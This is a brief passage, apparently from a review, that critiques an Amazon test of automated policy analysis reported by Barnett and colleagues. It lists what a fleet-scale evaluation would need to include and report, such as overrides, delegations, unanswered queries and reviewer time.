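Amazon's test comes closest in volume, but Barnett and colleagues do not report how many of the requests concerned AI agents. A test on a real fleet would have to include the overrides, delegations and separate engines that make the problem hard. Its results would also have to show how many queries ended without an answer and how long people took to judge the findings.
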